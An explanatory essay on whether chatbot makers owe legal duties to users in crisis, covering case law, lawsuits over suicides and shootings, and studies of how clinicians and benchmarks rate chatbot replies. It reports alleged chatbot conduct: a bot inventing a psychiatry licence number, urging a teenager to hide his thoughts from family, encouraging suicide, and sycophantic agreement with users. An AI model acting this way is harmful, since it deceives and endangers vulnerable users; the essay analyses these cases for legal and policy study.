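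The defence should work better when a chatbot repeats somebody else's text, such as a forum post it found through a web search. Users write many of the character descriptions on Character.AI, so the company could claim immunity for Emilie's one-line introduction as a doctor of psychiatry. It would have much more trouble claiming immunity for the licence number, which the model made up.

Families can also sue over a product's design instead of its words. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two boys who died in a high-speed car crash sued Snap over a Snapchat feature that let users display their speed on a photo or video. The appeals court refused immunity because the parents were accusing Snap of careless design, not of publishing another person's message. A claim that ChatGPT should have alerted Adam Raine's parents after its software flagged his messages fits that ruling well, and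 it doesn't require a court to decide who wrote the replies.

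## When does a chatbot's maker owe a duty to a person in crisis?

The Raines blame OpenAI partly for not telling anyone what their son Adam was writing to ChatGPT. Even if Section 230 and the First Amendment don't bar that claim, they still have to show that the company had a duty to tell someone or to protect him in some other way. A judge decides whether a duty exists, often before any jury hears the case. People who would apply a therapist's standard to chatbots tend to assume that the duty exists, while their opponents assume that it doesn't.

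### The rule against compulsory rescue

American courts seldom require one person to rescue another. If a hundred people watch a man drown, it is hard to decide which of them to hold liable, and so many people need help that a duty to provide it would have no obvious limit. In France, by contrast, anyone who knowingly leaves a person in danger when they could have helped safely can be imprisoned for up to five years. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that offence against a company if its software detected the danger but no employee knew of it.

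Most exceptions to the American rule depend on a relationship. A therapist has a duty to her patient because she is treating him, and a jailer has one to prisoners because they depend on him for their safety. A psychiatric hospital, or anyone else with control over a dangerous person, may have to protect other people from him.

A duty can also arise when someone starts to provide a service that he should recognise as necessary for another person's protection. Under section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, he must perform the service with care, and he is liable if his carelessness increases the danger or if the other person comes to harm by relying on him. In *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955), a barge ran aground after the light in a Coast Guard lighthouse failed. The Supreme Court accepted that the Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse there, but once it had led sailors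 to rely on one, it had to keep the light working or warn them that it was out.

This argument is strongest when a chatbot company offers a specific protection. Suppose a mother turns on one of the alert features that developers have begun to add, and stops checking her son's phone. If the alert never comes, she will have relied on it much as the sailors relied on the light. But the company's duty covers only the service it undertook to provide. A company that displays a crisis line has not promised to treat anyone, just as the Coast Guard had not promised to rescue ships. Section 299A's requirement of professional skill applies only if the company undertook professional work.

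Obstructing help is also different from doing nothing. In *Soldano v. O'Daniels* (1983), a man ran into a California bar to report that someone was threatening a customer at another bar nearby. The bartender refused to call the police or let him use the phone, and the customer was shot dead. An appeals court held that the bartender owed the victim a duty to make the call or allow it. If ChatGPT urged Adam Raine to keep his thoughts from his family, as his parents allege, OpenAI's position is closer to the bartender's than to a bystander's.

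Plaintiffs can establish a duty more easily when they complain about what a chatbot wrote than when they complain that the company failed to send an alert. California law holds people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, and a company can't claim it had no part in the harm if its own software made the user worse. A plaintiff who complains only about the missing alert generally has to show a special relationship. The state's supreme court confirmed in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) that policy considerations can limit a duty to protect but cannot create one.

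### When a suicide breaks the chain of causation

Duty and causation are separate requirements, but in suicide cases they are hard to keep apart. Courts now seldom let a defendant who was treating the patient argue that the suicide broke the chain of causation. If a court found that a chatbot's maker had taken on a similar duty, the maker would therefore also lose much of its defence on causation.

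Without that duty, a California family faces older rules. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a widow said that the defendants had deliberately threatened and accused her husband until he killed himself. The appeals court let her sue, because when someone intends to cause serious distress, the conduct need only be a substantial factor in the suicide. Carelessness had to cause a mental condition that left the person unable to control the impulse to die. If he understood what he was doing and could have stopped, the carelessness was not the legal cause of his death.

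Under this test, the family of a man whose psychosis deepened over weeks of conversation would have a stronger case than the family of a man who despaired but remained lucid, even if a chatbot had treated both equally badly. Chatbot companies do not set out to distress their users, so few families could use the more generous rule. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects the negligence claims to depend on causation. He notes that California now generally uses the substantial-factor test for negligence. A plaintiff who complains that nobody sent an alert must still show that an alert would probably have helped, although the test's wording sounds easier to satisfy.

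### *Nally v. Grace Community Church*

The closest precedent on duty is the Supreme Court of California's *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally, aged 24, belonged to a large Protestant church whose pastors offered Bible-based counselling. He became depressed after a girlfriend left him, and in March 1979 he attempted suicide. In hospital, he told two pastors separately that he was sorry he had survived. They told nobody, apparently because they assumed the staff knew how ill he was.

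A psychiatrist recommended that Nally enter a psychiatric hospital, but he and his father were reluctant. After his discharge, Nally stayed with one of the pastors, who encouraged him to keep his psychiatric appointments. A doctor who was a deacon of the church also wanted him hospitalized, and the psychiatrist offered to arrange an involuntary admission, but Nally's parents refused. Nally died on 1 April.

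Nally's parents sued the church and four pastors for "clergyman malpractice". An appeals court held that counsellors without a therapist's licence, religious or not, had a duty to refer suicidal people to professionals who could treat them. The state supreme court reversed, holding that the pastors did not have a duty just because they knew Nally might kill himself. It had recognised a duty to prevent suicide only where a hospital or a psychiatrist was caring for the patient, and the pastors had no control over Nally's surroundings.

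Chief Justice Malcolm Lucas also worried that a broad duty to refer could stifle free and religious counselling, and that people might stop confiding in counsellors if doing so could put them in a psychiatric ward. The legislature had exempted clergy from its licensing laws for counsellors. Four experts had testified that a counsellor should look into a person's suicidal tendencies and encourage them to get professional help, but Lucas found their standards vague.

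All seven justices agreed that the parents should lose, but Justice Marcus Kaufman, joined by one colleague, thought that the pastors had owed Nally a duty. They had published a counselling guide that claimed competence over "every emotional problem" without a gross physical cause, including suicide and schizophrenia. Because they had invited him to rely on them, Kaufman reasoned, they had to recognise the limits of their competence and advise him to see a doctor, which he thought they had done. The majority did not wholly reject this reasoning. A footnote in its opinion left room for liability when unlicensed counsellors "hold themselves out as professionals".

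### Whether a chatbot is more like the pastor or the therapist

OpenAI has good reasons to prefer the comparison with the pastor. It has no more control over a user's home than the church had over Nally's. Most people who talk to ChatGPT about their sadness have not asked for treatment, and many may confide in it because nothing will happen as a result. Lucas's fear that people would stop talking applies at least as strongly to them as to Nally's fellow churchgoers.

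But several of the court's reasons do not apply to a chatbot. Lucas was reluctant to extend liability to "voluntary, noncommercial and noncustodial relationships", but OpenAI runs a business. A court could judge ChatGPT's replies without interpreting Scripture. California's legislature favored the clergy, but its SB 243 requires companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis service, which is close to the duty the court refused to create in 1988. SB 243 also gives judges a more precise standard than Nally's experts offered.

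The footnote on counsellors who pose as professionals clearly covers a chatbot that claims to have a licence, and probably one sold as a treatment for depression. It is harder to apply to general-purpose chatbots. OpenAI has said that it works closely with mental health clinicians on how ChatGPT responds in sensitive moments, and a plaintiff could present that as a claim to competence. But the pastors claimed far more in their guide, and the majority still regarded them only as pastors.

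The judges in *Tarasoff* wrote that legal duties "are not discoverable facts of nature" but conclusions that someone should be liable for a certain kind of harm. Knowing how a language model works therefore can't settle whether the law should treat it like a pastor. It is better to ask which duty would do more good than harm. Kaufman's modest duty to advise a suicidal person to see a doctor seems easy to justify for any chatbot that people confide in, because giving that advice costs the company almost nothing and reveals nothing to anyone else.

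Kaufman's standard would also change little. The repeated suggestions to seek help that OpenAI cites in Adam Raine's case would have met it if ChatGPT had written nothing else. But the pastors had steered Nally towards doctors, and a chatbot that recommends a crisis line in one message and secrecy in the next has not given the advice Kaufman had in mind.

### *Tarasoff* and threats to other people

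A duty to tell someone else is much more intrusive, and it comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from a summer in Brazil. He did not name Tatiana Tarasoff, but the psychologist could easily have identified her. At the psychologist's request, campus police detained Poddar. They released him after he promised to stay away from her, and the psychologist's superior ordered no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

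The court held that a therapist's relationship with a patient can create a duty to protect the person he threatens. Once a therapist determines that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, or should have determined it by the standards of her profession, she must use reasonable care to protect the victim. That could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. The campus police had held Poddar in custody, but they had no duty to protect Tarasoff because her parents had not shown a relationship between him and the police that would create one.

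Psychiatrists objected that they could not predict violence and tended to overpredict it. The court answered that Poddar's therapists had predicted the killing, and added that unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay for the lives of possible victims".

Many states followed the decision, though not uniformly. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Anat Lior (2026) counts 29 states where therapists have a mandatory duty to warn or protect. Another 17 allow but do not require therapists to disclose a threat, and four recognise no such duty in any form. California put its rule into statute in 1985, and therapists there can now satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

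*Tarasoff* gives much less support to claims involving people who threaten only themselves. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court refused to extend it to a psychiatrist who had not told a patient's parents that she was suicidal, reasoning that such a duty could discourage patients from speaking openly. The majority in *Nally* agreed. A psychiatrist must still treat a suicidal outpatient competently, and may decide that this means involving the family, but *Tarasoff* does not require her to call them. A plaintiff who argues that a chatbot company had to alert an adult user's relatives, because a therapist would have had to, is asking for more than California requires of therapists. The Raines have a stronger argument because Adam was 16 and parents ordinarily have a say in a child's care.

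### What OpenAI knew about two shootings

Eighteen-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother on 10 February 2026, then five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a complaint described in Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). The lawyers allege that safety staff urged the company to notify the authorities and that its leaders chose to deactivate the account instead. She later opened a second account.

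Sam Altman apologised to Tumbler Ridge in April for not alerting the police, but OpenAI denies that it was obliged to. In a motion to dismiss the victims' suits, which became public on 7 December, the company argues that it has no "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist" would when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) also reports the company's claims that ChatGPT refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

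OpenAI's best point is that reports of the conversations describe violent scenarios without naming a victim. A therapist in California would owe a duty only if a victim were reasonably identifiable. OpenAI can also compare itself to the campus police in *Tarasoff*, who knew of a danger but had no relationship with the dangerous man that would create a duty.

The families' best point is that people at OpenAI read the conversations and, if the allegations are true, some of them concluded that the user was dangerous, as Poddar's therapists had concluded about him. A jury would not need an expert to say whether the staff should have recognised the danger. Banning her account did little to protect anyone, since it only stopped her from using ChatGPT until she opened another one. OpenAI's threshold for calling the police also looks stricter than the law's. The company required an immediate risk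 of severe harm, whereas Poddar made his threat about two months before the killing, when his victim was on another continent.

California law may not apply. OpenAI argued in September that the suits belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, schools and mental health services (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The American judge does not appear to have ruled on either of OpenAI's requests. Canadian courts have been more cautious than California's. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), Canada's Supreme Court allowed a psychiatrist to reveal a man's plans to kill, without deciding whether the psychiatrist had to.

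The 2025 shooting at Florida State University raises a harder question because OpenAI argues, in a motion reported by Law360, that it could not have known the gunman's plans. If so, the plaintiffs must establish that the company had a duty to look for threats, not only to act on known ones. In Florida, even psychiatrists once had no duty to warn. A state appeals court rejected *Tarasoff* in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), largely because it thought violence too hard to predict.

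A Californian woman's suit against OpenAI resembles *Tarasoff* more closely than either shooting does. Her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to harass her. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports her allegations that the company deactivated his account over a possible weapons threat, and that a human team restored it the next day after reviewing activity that included the names of his targets. She also says she reported him herself. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), her lawyers rely partly on negligent entrustment, the rule that makes a person liable for lending a car to someone he knows is drunk. This rule avoids the comparison with a therapist because the lender's duty comes from lending the car.

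### Lior's narrow duty and the reward for not looking

Lior would give AI companies a limited duty to protect or warn, mainly for conversations their systems have already flagged as potentially dangerous. A company might have to restrict the account or, in extreme cases, alert the authorities or an emergency contact. She considers Tumbler Ridge relatively straightforward because software flagged the conversations and people then reviewed them. Her approach also lets a court apply ordinary negligence law without first deciding whether a chatbot is a product.

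Lior would extend the idea to some cases of self-harm, citing *Gavalas v. Google*. In March 2026, a father sued over the death of his son Jonathan, who had come to regard Google's chatbot Gemini as a romantic partner. According to her account of the complaint, the chatbot encouraged Jonathan to take his own life, and Google's systems flagged his account for sensitive content 38 times in five weeks, but no one restricted it. She thinks so many warnings could support a claim that Google should have stepped in.

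The 38 flags in five weeks are not conclusive, since a novelist writing about suicide might collect as many. Google would have needed to know what the conversations contained, but someone there could have read them, and five weeks was ample time. Under *Bellah*, even a psychiatrist has no general duty to tell relatives, so the claim that Google should have changed how Gemini talked to him is stronger than the claim that it should have alerted his family.

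Lior also thinks the duty might fit AI companies better than therapists, because the companies owe their users less confidentiality. This describes the law accurately, but it is an uncomfortable reason for disclosing more, because many users don't know how weak their legal protection is and write to chatbots as if it were strong.

Her most important warning is that a broad duty might lead companies to stop monitoring conversations so that they don't learn of dangers they would have to act on. Lior expects courts not to excuse deliberate ignorance. *Tarasoff* avoided this problem by covering dangers that a therapist should have recognised, so a therapist could not escape the duty by declining to ask. Applied to a chatbot, that rule would require a company to search everyone's conversations. SB 243's referral rule is a middle course, because companies must watch for suicidal thoughts but need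 not report anyone to the police.

### How many alerts would be wrong

Whether a company should alert anyone about a user in crisis depends partly on how often it would be mistaken. This example assumes a chatbot with 800 million weekly users, 1.2 million of them at risk, in line with OpenAI's 2025 estimate. It also assumes a detector that catches 90% of those at risk. Nobody has established that detection rate or how often such a detector would raise false alarms.

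| | Wrongly flags 0.1% of other users | Wrongly flags 1% of other users |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk whom the detector flags | 1,080,000 | 1,080,000 |
| People at risk whom it misses | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Other people whom it flags | 798,800 | 7,988,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 57% | 12% |
| Staff needed to spend five minutes on each flag, at 30 hours a week | About 5,200 | About 25,000 |

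If a crisis detector wrongly flagged one in every hundred users who were not in danger, seven out of eight of its flags would be mistakes, because those users far outnumber people in crisis. If every flag led to a police visit, police would visit eight million people a week who were in no danger. Some of those visits would end badly, as police encounters with distressed people sometimes do.

Even a correct flag does not mean that someone is about to die. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people a year die by suicide. If the 800 million users, roughly a tenth of humanity, died by suicide at the global average rate, about 1,400 of them would die each week. Even if the detector flagged all 1,400, they would be about one in 770 of the people it correctly flagged.

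Planned violence against others is rarer still. If one user in a million were planning an attack, the more accurate detector would flag 720 of the 800 attackers, along with about 800,000 innocent people. Fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct. The court that called unnecessary warnings a reasonable tradeoff had in mind a therapist who knew her patient and might face the decision a few times in her career.

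These figures weigh against automatic alerts, but a company can still show a crisis line on a weak signal, because a mistake does the user little harm. It should call the police only if a person has read the conversation and found a serious and specific danger. The families allege that someone at OpenAI made roughly this finding. Human review would also require employees to read the private conversations of hundreds of thousands of people who were never at risk. Lior adds that a broad duty might encourage surveillance that governments could misuse, and might in some situations violate the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches.

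Alerting relatives is gentler than calling the police, but the company doesn't know the family. An alert could reach the husband whose violence a woman had been describing, or reveal to a teenager's parents that he is gay. Lior suggests that even adult users might name an emergency contact, so they would know in advance whom the company might call. People with nobody to name would still have only the crisis line.

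## Can experts define competent care by a chatbot, and do chatbots give it?

If a court finds that a chatbot's maker owed a duty to a user in crisis, the professional standard requires a clinician to read the conversation and tell the jury what a competent clinician would have written. People who want to hold chatbots to a therapist's standard assume that clinicians can do this and that most would judge the conversation similarly. If clinicians disagree, the verdict could depend on which expert each side hired.

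Good evidence on whether experts can define competent care by a chatbot comes from research done to train or test AI models. Researchers ask clinicians to rate chatbot replies, and careful teams give the same replies to several clinicians and publish how often their ratings match.

### How often clinicians agree

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 replies to people in serious distress agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Doctors reviewing malpractice files agreed about as often, in 70% to 75% of cases, in the studies that Peters collected. But some agreement happens by chance. If two clinicians each approved 70% of replies at random, they would agree on 58% of them. Agreement of 75% is only about two fifths of the way from 58% to perfect agreement.

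Independent researchers usually measure agreement with scores that correct for chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The most discouraging result is in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then independently rated 360 replies from four models on eight qualities, such as empathy and likelihood of harm. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide and self-harm than about attention deficit disorder, where the clinical guidelines are looser.

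Interviews showed that each psychiatrist had been consistent. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone and passed most replies that could not. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and never try again. The third wanted replies to allow for the user's culture, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. This psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that the first psychiatrist gave a 4.

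Three psychiatrists are a small sample, and they rated each reply without the conversation around it. Scores of this kind also fall when the replies are of similar quality, because there is less real difference for raters to detect. Still, a lawyer could call any of the three to testify, and they could honestly disagree about whether the same reply was acceptable.

Clinicians agree much more often when they use a detailed marking guide. In an early trial of a suicide-safety test called VERA-MH, 15 clinicians matched one another on only 36% to 48% of ratings, according to the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025). *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial with a revised guide, training and regular feedback. Three of its six clinicians rated each of the 90 simulated conversations, and their agreement score reached 0.77. All six worked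 for Spring Health, which developed the test, and this probably helped them apply the guide in the same way. Even then, the most common disagreement was also the most serious. In about 5% of all pairs of ratings, one clinician saw best practice where another saw a high potential for harm.

How often clinicians agree depends as much on the question they are asked as on the guide they use. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 151 conversations. Any two of them gave the same answer 98% of the time on items about the chatbot's clinical judgement and 82% of the time on whether it had explored the risk properly. They agreed 66% of the time on how severe the suicide risk was, mostly because one clinician called the danger high and another called it imminent. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test built on teenagers' conversations, three clinicians reached an agreement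 score of only 0.55, largely because they disagreed about whether a rule applied to the conversation at all.

Clinicians disagree most about when a conversation went wrong. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement of 0.64 when clinicians marked a chatbot's final reply against a list of criteria. When they marked the same conversations message by message, agreement fell to about 0.03, and the researchers dropped that part of the study. So if an expert tells a jury that a chatbot failed at the fourteenth message rather than the twentieth, few colleagues would give the same opinion.

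Expert testimony is more reliable about a particular omission, such as never asking about suicide, than about tone or how urgent the danger was. Experts who use the same marking guide also agree partly because some arguments were settled when the guide was written, and opposing experts in a trial share no guide unless the profession has written one. The law allows some disagreement, because a therapist meets the standard by following any respectable school of thought. But that rule would often favour the developer, whose lawyers would only need to find one such school that accepts the chatbot's reply.

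### How the models of 2025 did

Shah, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs*, sent six models messages that would require an American therapist to assess the danger. Clinicians checked 180 replies for five behaviours: naming the risk, showing empathy, encouraging the person to seek help, giving a specific resource, and inviting them to keep talking. Claude named the risk every time, while ChatGPT, Grok and Llama did so less than half the time. ChatGPT always expressed empathy, but told a person who heard voices that it could not provide the support they needed. The researchers concluded that none of the models met a satisfactory clinical standard. Each reply answered a single message, so the study could not show whether a model would ask the right follow-up question.

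In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study. They sorted crises into six types: suicidal thoughts, self-harm, acute anxiety, violent thoughts, drug or alcohol emergencies, and dangerous risk-taking. They then sent about 2,000 messages from public datasets to each of five models three times. About 60% of the messages showed no crisis. One of the five models, GPT-4o mini, scored all the replies, including its own, from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

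Harmful replies were rare overall, from 0.3% for GPT-5 nano to 2.8% for Grok 4 Fast. The gap was wider on messages about self-harm, where 17.5% of Grok's replies were harmful, compared with 1.2% of GPT-5 nano's. Grok was a mainstream product at the time, so a family suing over such a reply could have shown that a small, cheap rival did far better.

Four experts labelled a sample of the messages, and their agreement was only 0.55. When one expert saw an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time. A chatbot that treats a panicking user as merely worried may be making a mistake that professionals also make.

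### How current models do

These results are out of date, because all the models in both studies have newer successors. The best 2026 tests also use longer conversations. In *K-Bench*, a program plays a patient for up to 20 turns, and signs of suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or drug misuse emerge gradually. Vowels and colleagues tested 33 models, in 125 versions with different settings, with 200 of these simulated patients. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 99 out of 100. Claude Fable 5 scored highest on handling risk, with 96, while the weakest version scored 52.

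Nearly every model responded supportively and avoided obvious errors, but models differed in how well they explored the risk, for example by asking what the person intended and what was keeping them safe. Scores for exploring risk ranged from 22 to 93 and averaged 80. Telling a model to behave as a therapist did not reliably help, and it lowered the risk score in 37 of 61 comparisons. Giving models more time to reason made no difference on average.

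*DistressBench* reports less favorable results. Clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, most of them one to three messages long. For each conversation, they also edited a list of things a good reply should do and weighted each by importance. The best of the 25 models met 88% of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71%. Models did no better when the danger was more urgent.

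The most common problem was failing to act fully on a danger that the model had recognised. In 35% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it left out at least one step that clinicians wanted, such as suggesting a particular crisis service. But Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help. The other 5.5% offered none, which would affect a great many people at ChatGPT's scale.

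GPT-5.5 scored almost perfectly on *K-Bench*, by Vowels and colleagues, while the typical model tested on *DistressBench*, by Rein and colleagues, missed more than a quarter of what clinicians asked for. A developer's lawyer would cite the first result and a family's lawyer the second, but the two tests partly measure different things. *K-Bench* does not penalize a chatbot for missing steps that the conversation never reached, whereas *DistressBench* grades only the final reply, so a crisis number given two messages earlier does not count.

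Longer replies also score higher in *DistressBench*, because each extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. The leading model, Muse Spark 1.2, had a median reply length of 747 words and would have fallen from first place to seventh if scores were adjusted for length. Someone in acute distress may not read that much, and a therapist who spoke for five minutes without stopping would lose marks.

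Neither test is long enough to show whether safeguards weaken over hundreds of messages, which is the worry in the Raines' case. Rein and colleagues collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers tried to make one small Google model fail. Eighteen had at least one serious failing, most often excessive agreement with the user. Because the testers were trying to cause these failings, the results show that they can occur in this model, but not how often ordinary users would encounter them.

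OpenAI's figures on long conversations are hard to use. In October 2025, it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. In May 2026, it reported that safe responses had improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. A rate of 95% cannot rise by half, so the second test must have been harder, but OpenAI did not publish the starting rate. The rate could have risen from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, and a jury would see those two products very differently.

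### How well people do the same work

Human professionals would not score 100 either. In *DistressBench*, clinicians wrote the reference answers with the criteria in front of them, and those answers still met only 98.7% of the criteria.

The best evidence on crisis lines is old. In a 2007 study by Brian Mishara and colleagues, observers listened unannounced to 2,611 calls to 14 American crisis centres. The person answering never asked whether the caller was thinking of suicide in about half of the 1,431 crisis calls analysed, and the quality of help varied greatly between centres. The national network has since adopted standards that require workers to ask, so they probably do better today. In a later randomised trial by Madelyn Gould and colleagues, callers were less distressed and less suicidal by the end of the call when their counsellor had taken a well-known training course, but the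 course did not make counsellors' assessments of risk more thorough.

The figures for chatbots are similar. Bentley and colleagues used an AI judge to rate simulated users' conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and an early version of Gemini 3. It rated half of them as having a high potential for harm because the chatbot had not properly checked whether the user was suicidal or in danger. The comparison is loose, since some people who called the crisis centres had other problems and most of the simulated users did not. But a developer could fairly ask why it should pay damages for an omission that was routine among people trained for the work.

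Therapists did better than chatbots on one short written test, but results on another were mixed. In 2025, Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford gave 16 therapists and several chatbots the same messages, some from people with suicidal thoughts or delusions. The therapists answered appropriately 93% of the time, and the general-purpose models about 80%. Ryan McBain and colleagues tested chatbots on an established exam in which people judge possible replies to a suicidal person. Claude 3.5 Sonnet outscored trained professionals from earlier studies, GPT-4o did about as well as counsellors with master's degrees, and Gemini did about as well as school staff before any training.

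Recognising a good reply is easier than writing one, though. Rein and colleagues showed models their own reply beside one that met a criterion theirs had missed. In most cases the model could identify the better reply if it was told the criterion, but chose its own if it was not.

Outside crises, clinicians often prefer the chatbot's answer. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) used 90 questions posted on a public site where therapists reply. The raters, 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists, did not know who had written each answer. They rated the chatbots' answers as clearer and more supportive than the therapists', though most still said they would rather get help from a human. In *Mind Companion* (2026), eleven mental health professionals and trainees compared replies by GPT-5.2 with what a real therapist had said at the same point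 in a session. They gave GPT-5.2 an average of 5.3 and the therapist 3.5. Neither study involved anyone in danger, and the second comparison favors the chatbot because spoken remarks often look clumsy on the page and a therapist who says little may be waiting for the patient to go on.

Nobody predicts suicide well. In 2017, Joseph Franklin and colleagues pooled 365 studies from 50 years of research and found that prediction was only slightly better than chance and had not improved. According to Vowels and colleagues, later studies show that clinicians predict suicide attempts somewhat better than chance, but they miss many of the people who go on to attempt suicide, and most of the people they flag do not.

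Courts already judge a therapist's process rather than her foresight, and the same approach suits chatbots. A jury can't reasonably find that a chatbot should have predicted a user's death, but it can ask whether the chatbot took account of what the user had written, asked the obvious question and gave a sensible answer. This weakens a common argument that crisis work should be reserved for professionals because only they can tell who is in danger. Their advantage lies more in what they can do next, such as calling the person the following morning.

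### Two experts read the same conversations

An invented case shows what the experts could tell a jury. Nadia is 38 and lost her job in the spring. On Monday she asks a general-purpose chatbot to help her write to her sister, who has agreed to take her dog for good. On Wednesday she asks how to list her bank accounts and passwords so that someone else could follow the list. On Friday night she writes that she hasn't slept properly for weeks and that things will be easier for everyone by Monday, and she thanks the chatbot for being so patient with her.

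The chatbot writes a warm letter about the dog and a clear list of accounts. On Friday it tells her she has been carrying a lot, offers advice on sleep, and suggests talking to a friend or a professional. It never asks whether she is thinking of suicide. She attempts suicide on Sunday, survives with lasting injuries, and sues.

Her clinical expert, a psychologist, accepts that none of the messages is alarming alone. People give away dogs because they are moving, and they write down passwords as a precaution. But by Friday Nadia had given up something she loved, put her affairs in order, and implied that others would be better off soon. The psychologist testifies that any competent clinician would have asked her directly about suicide at that point. He or she adds that research has found no evidence that asking causes suicidal thoughts.

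On cross-examination, the company's lawyer asks whether she would have noticed anything without knowing the outcome, and which message should have prompted the question. If she names Wednesday's, she is making a kind of judgement that clinicians hardly agree on. She does better to keep to Friday and the one omission. The lawyer also points out that a therapist would have had notes from Monday and Wednesday, whereas a chatbot may start each conversation afresh.

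The second expert, an engineer, can answer that. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that ChatGPT could keep short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs and use them in later conversations, so carrying the information forward was feasible by then. Because a model's replies vary between runs, she has also replayed Friday's conversation 200 times with such a summary added. The chatbot asked about suicide in 130 runs, and a more sensitive version asked in 185.

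She has tested both versions on 1,000 conversations with people who really are moving abroad and are giving away pets and sharing passwords. The existing version asks 30 of them whether they are suicidal, and the sensitive version asks 180.

Both witnesses may be right, but they are answering different questions. The psychologist is describing a failure on one Friday night, and it doesn't matter to her that the chatbot would have asked in 130 other runs. The engineer thinks Nadia had bad luck with a system that usually works, and that what matters is how often it should work. The psychologist can't answer that, because her profession has never set an acceptable rate for missing a suicidal patient. She can only say that 150 unnecessary questions are a small burden, which is a value judgement the jury can make without her.

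The engineer depends on clinicians more than is clear from her figures. She counted a run as safe if the chatbot asked directly about suicide, a rule that somebody had to choose. If her rule had accepted any suggestion to see a professional, the chatbot's response on the night itself would have counted as safe. The company's lawyer will ask who chose the rule, and she isn't qualified to defend it.

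The psychologist can just as easily testify beyond her expertise. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* argues that chatbots fail people in distress because companies train them to keep users engaged. The judge should not let her repeat that claim to the jury, because a transcript can't show why a model produced a reply. A well-prepared legal team would have the psychologist write the rule, the engineer measure how often the chatbot follows it, and a third witness explain how often people follow it.

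### Whom to compare the chatbot with

The third witness needs to know which people to compare the chatbot with. Nadia's lawyers, the company's lawyers and the judge might each have a different group in mind, and the choice could decide the case.

| Compared with | What the chatbot should have done on Friday | How it fares | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A psychologist | Connect the three conversations, ask about suicide, write a safety plan and arrange to speak again | Fails clearly | She would have had a patient, a file and a telephone number |
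| A trained crisis volunteer | Ask about suicide, listen, and bring in emergency help if the danger was immediate | Fails by the volunteer's training, but may pass by what volunteers did in 2007 | Volunteers have a supervisor in the room |
| The best available chatbot | Whatever the leading model does in the same test | Depends on the test and the date | The standard moves whenever a rival releases a new model |

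A psychologist is the natural comparison for a therapy chatbot that offers to treat depression, because its maker has invited that comparison, but a poor one for a general-purpose chatbot. The Restatement compares a provider with similar providers in similar circumstances, and psychologists don't meet strangers by text at midnight with no appointment to follow. In states where an expert must practise the defendant's own profession, it isn't clear who would qualify to testify.

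A crisis volunteer's circumstances are much closer to a chatbot's. She talks with strangers, often by text, has no file on them, and may never talk to them again. She doesn't diagnose or treat. Her training takes weeks rather than years and comes down to a list of actions short enough to fit on a card. Such a list helps a witness who has to persuade a jury that the standard is real. Clinicians also agree most about specific actions like these.

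Under the Restatement's test, it doesn't help the company that half the workers in an old study left the question out if the crisis lines' own standards require it. A chatbot also can't be excused for fatigue, as a volunteer might be, because it doesn't get tired. But it can't turn to a supervisor unless its maker has hired one, so a fair comparison would leave out the volunteer's power to send help, or treat that as a separate question about the company's staffing.

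The best available chatbot shows what was possible, but that doesn't mean a careful chatbot must do the same. In *DistressBench*, the median model met 8% of the criteria for telling users about the limits of AI support, but one met 85%, so the others could presumably have done it. Judge Hand used similar reasoning about radios on tugs. However, the clinicians agreed poorly about whether a reply had met those criteria, and the third psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study cared far more about such reminders than the first.

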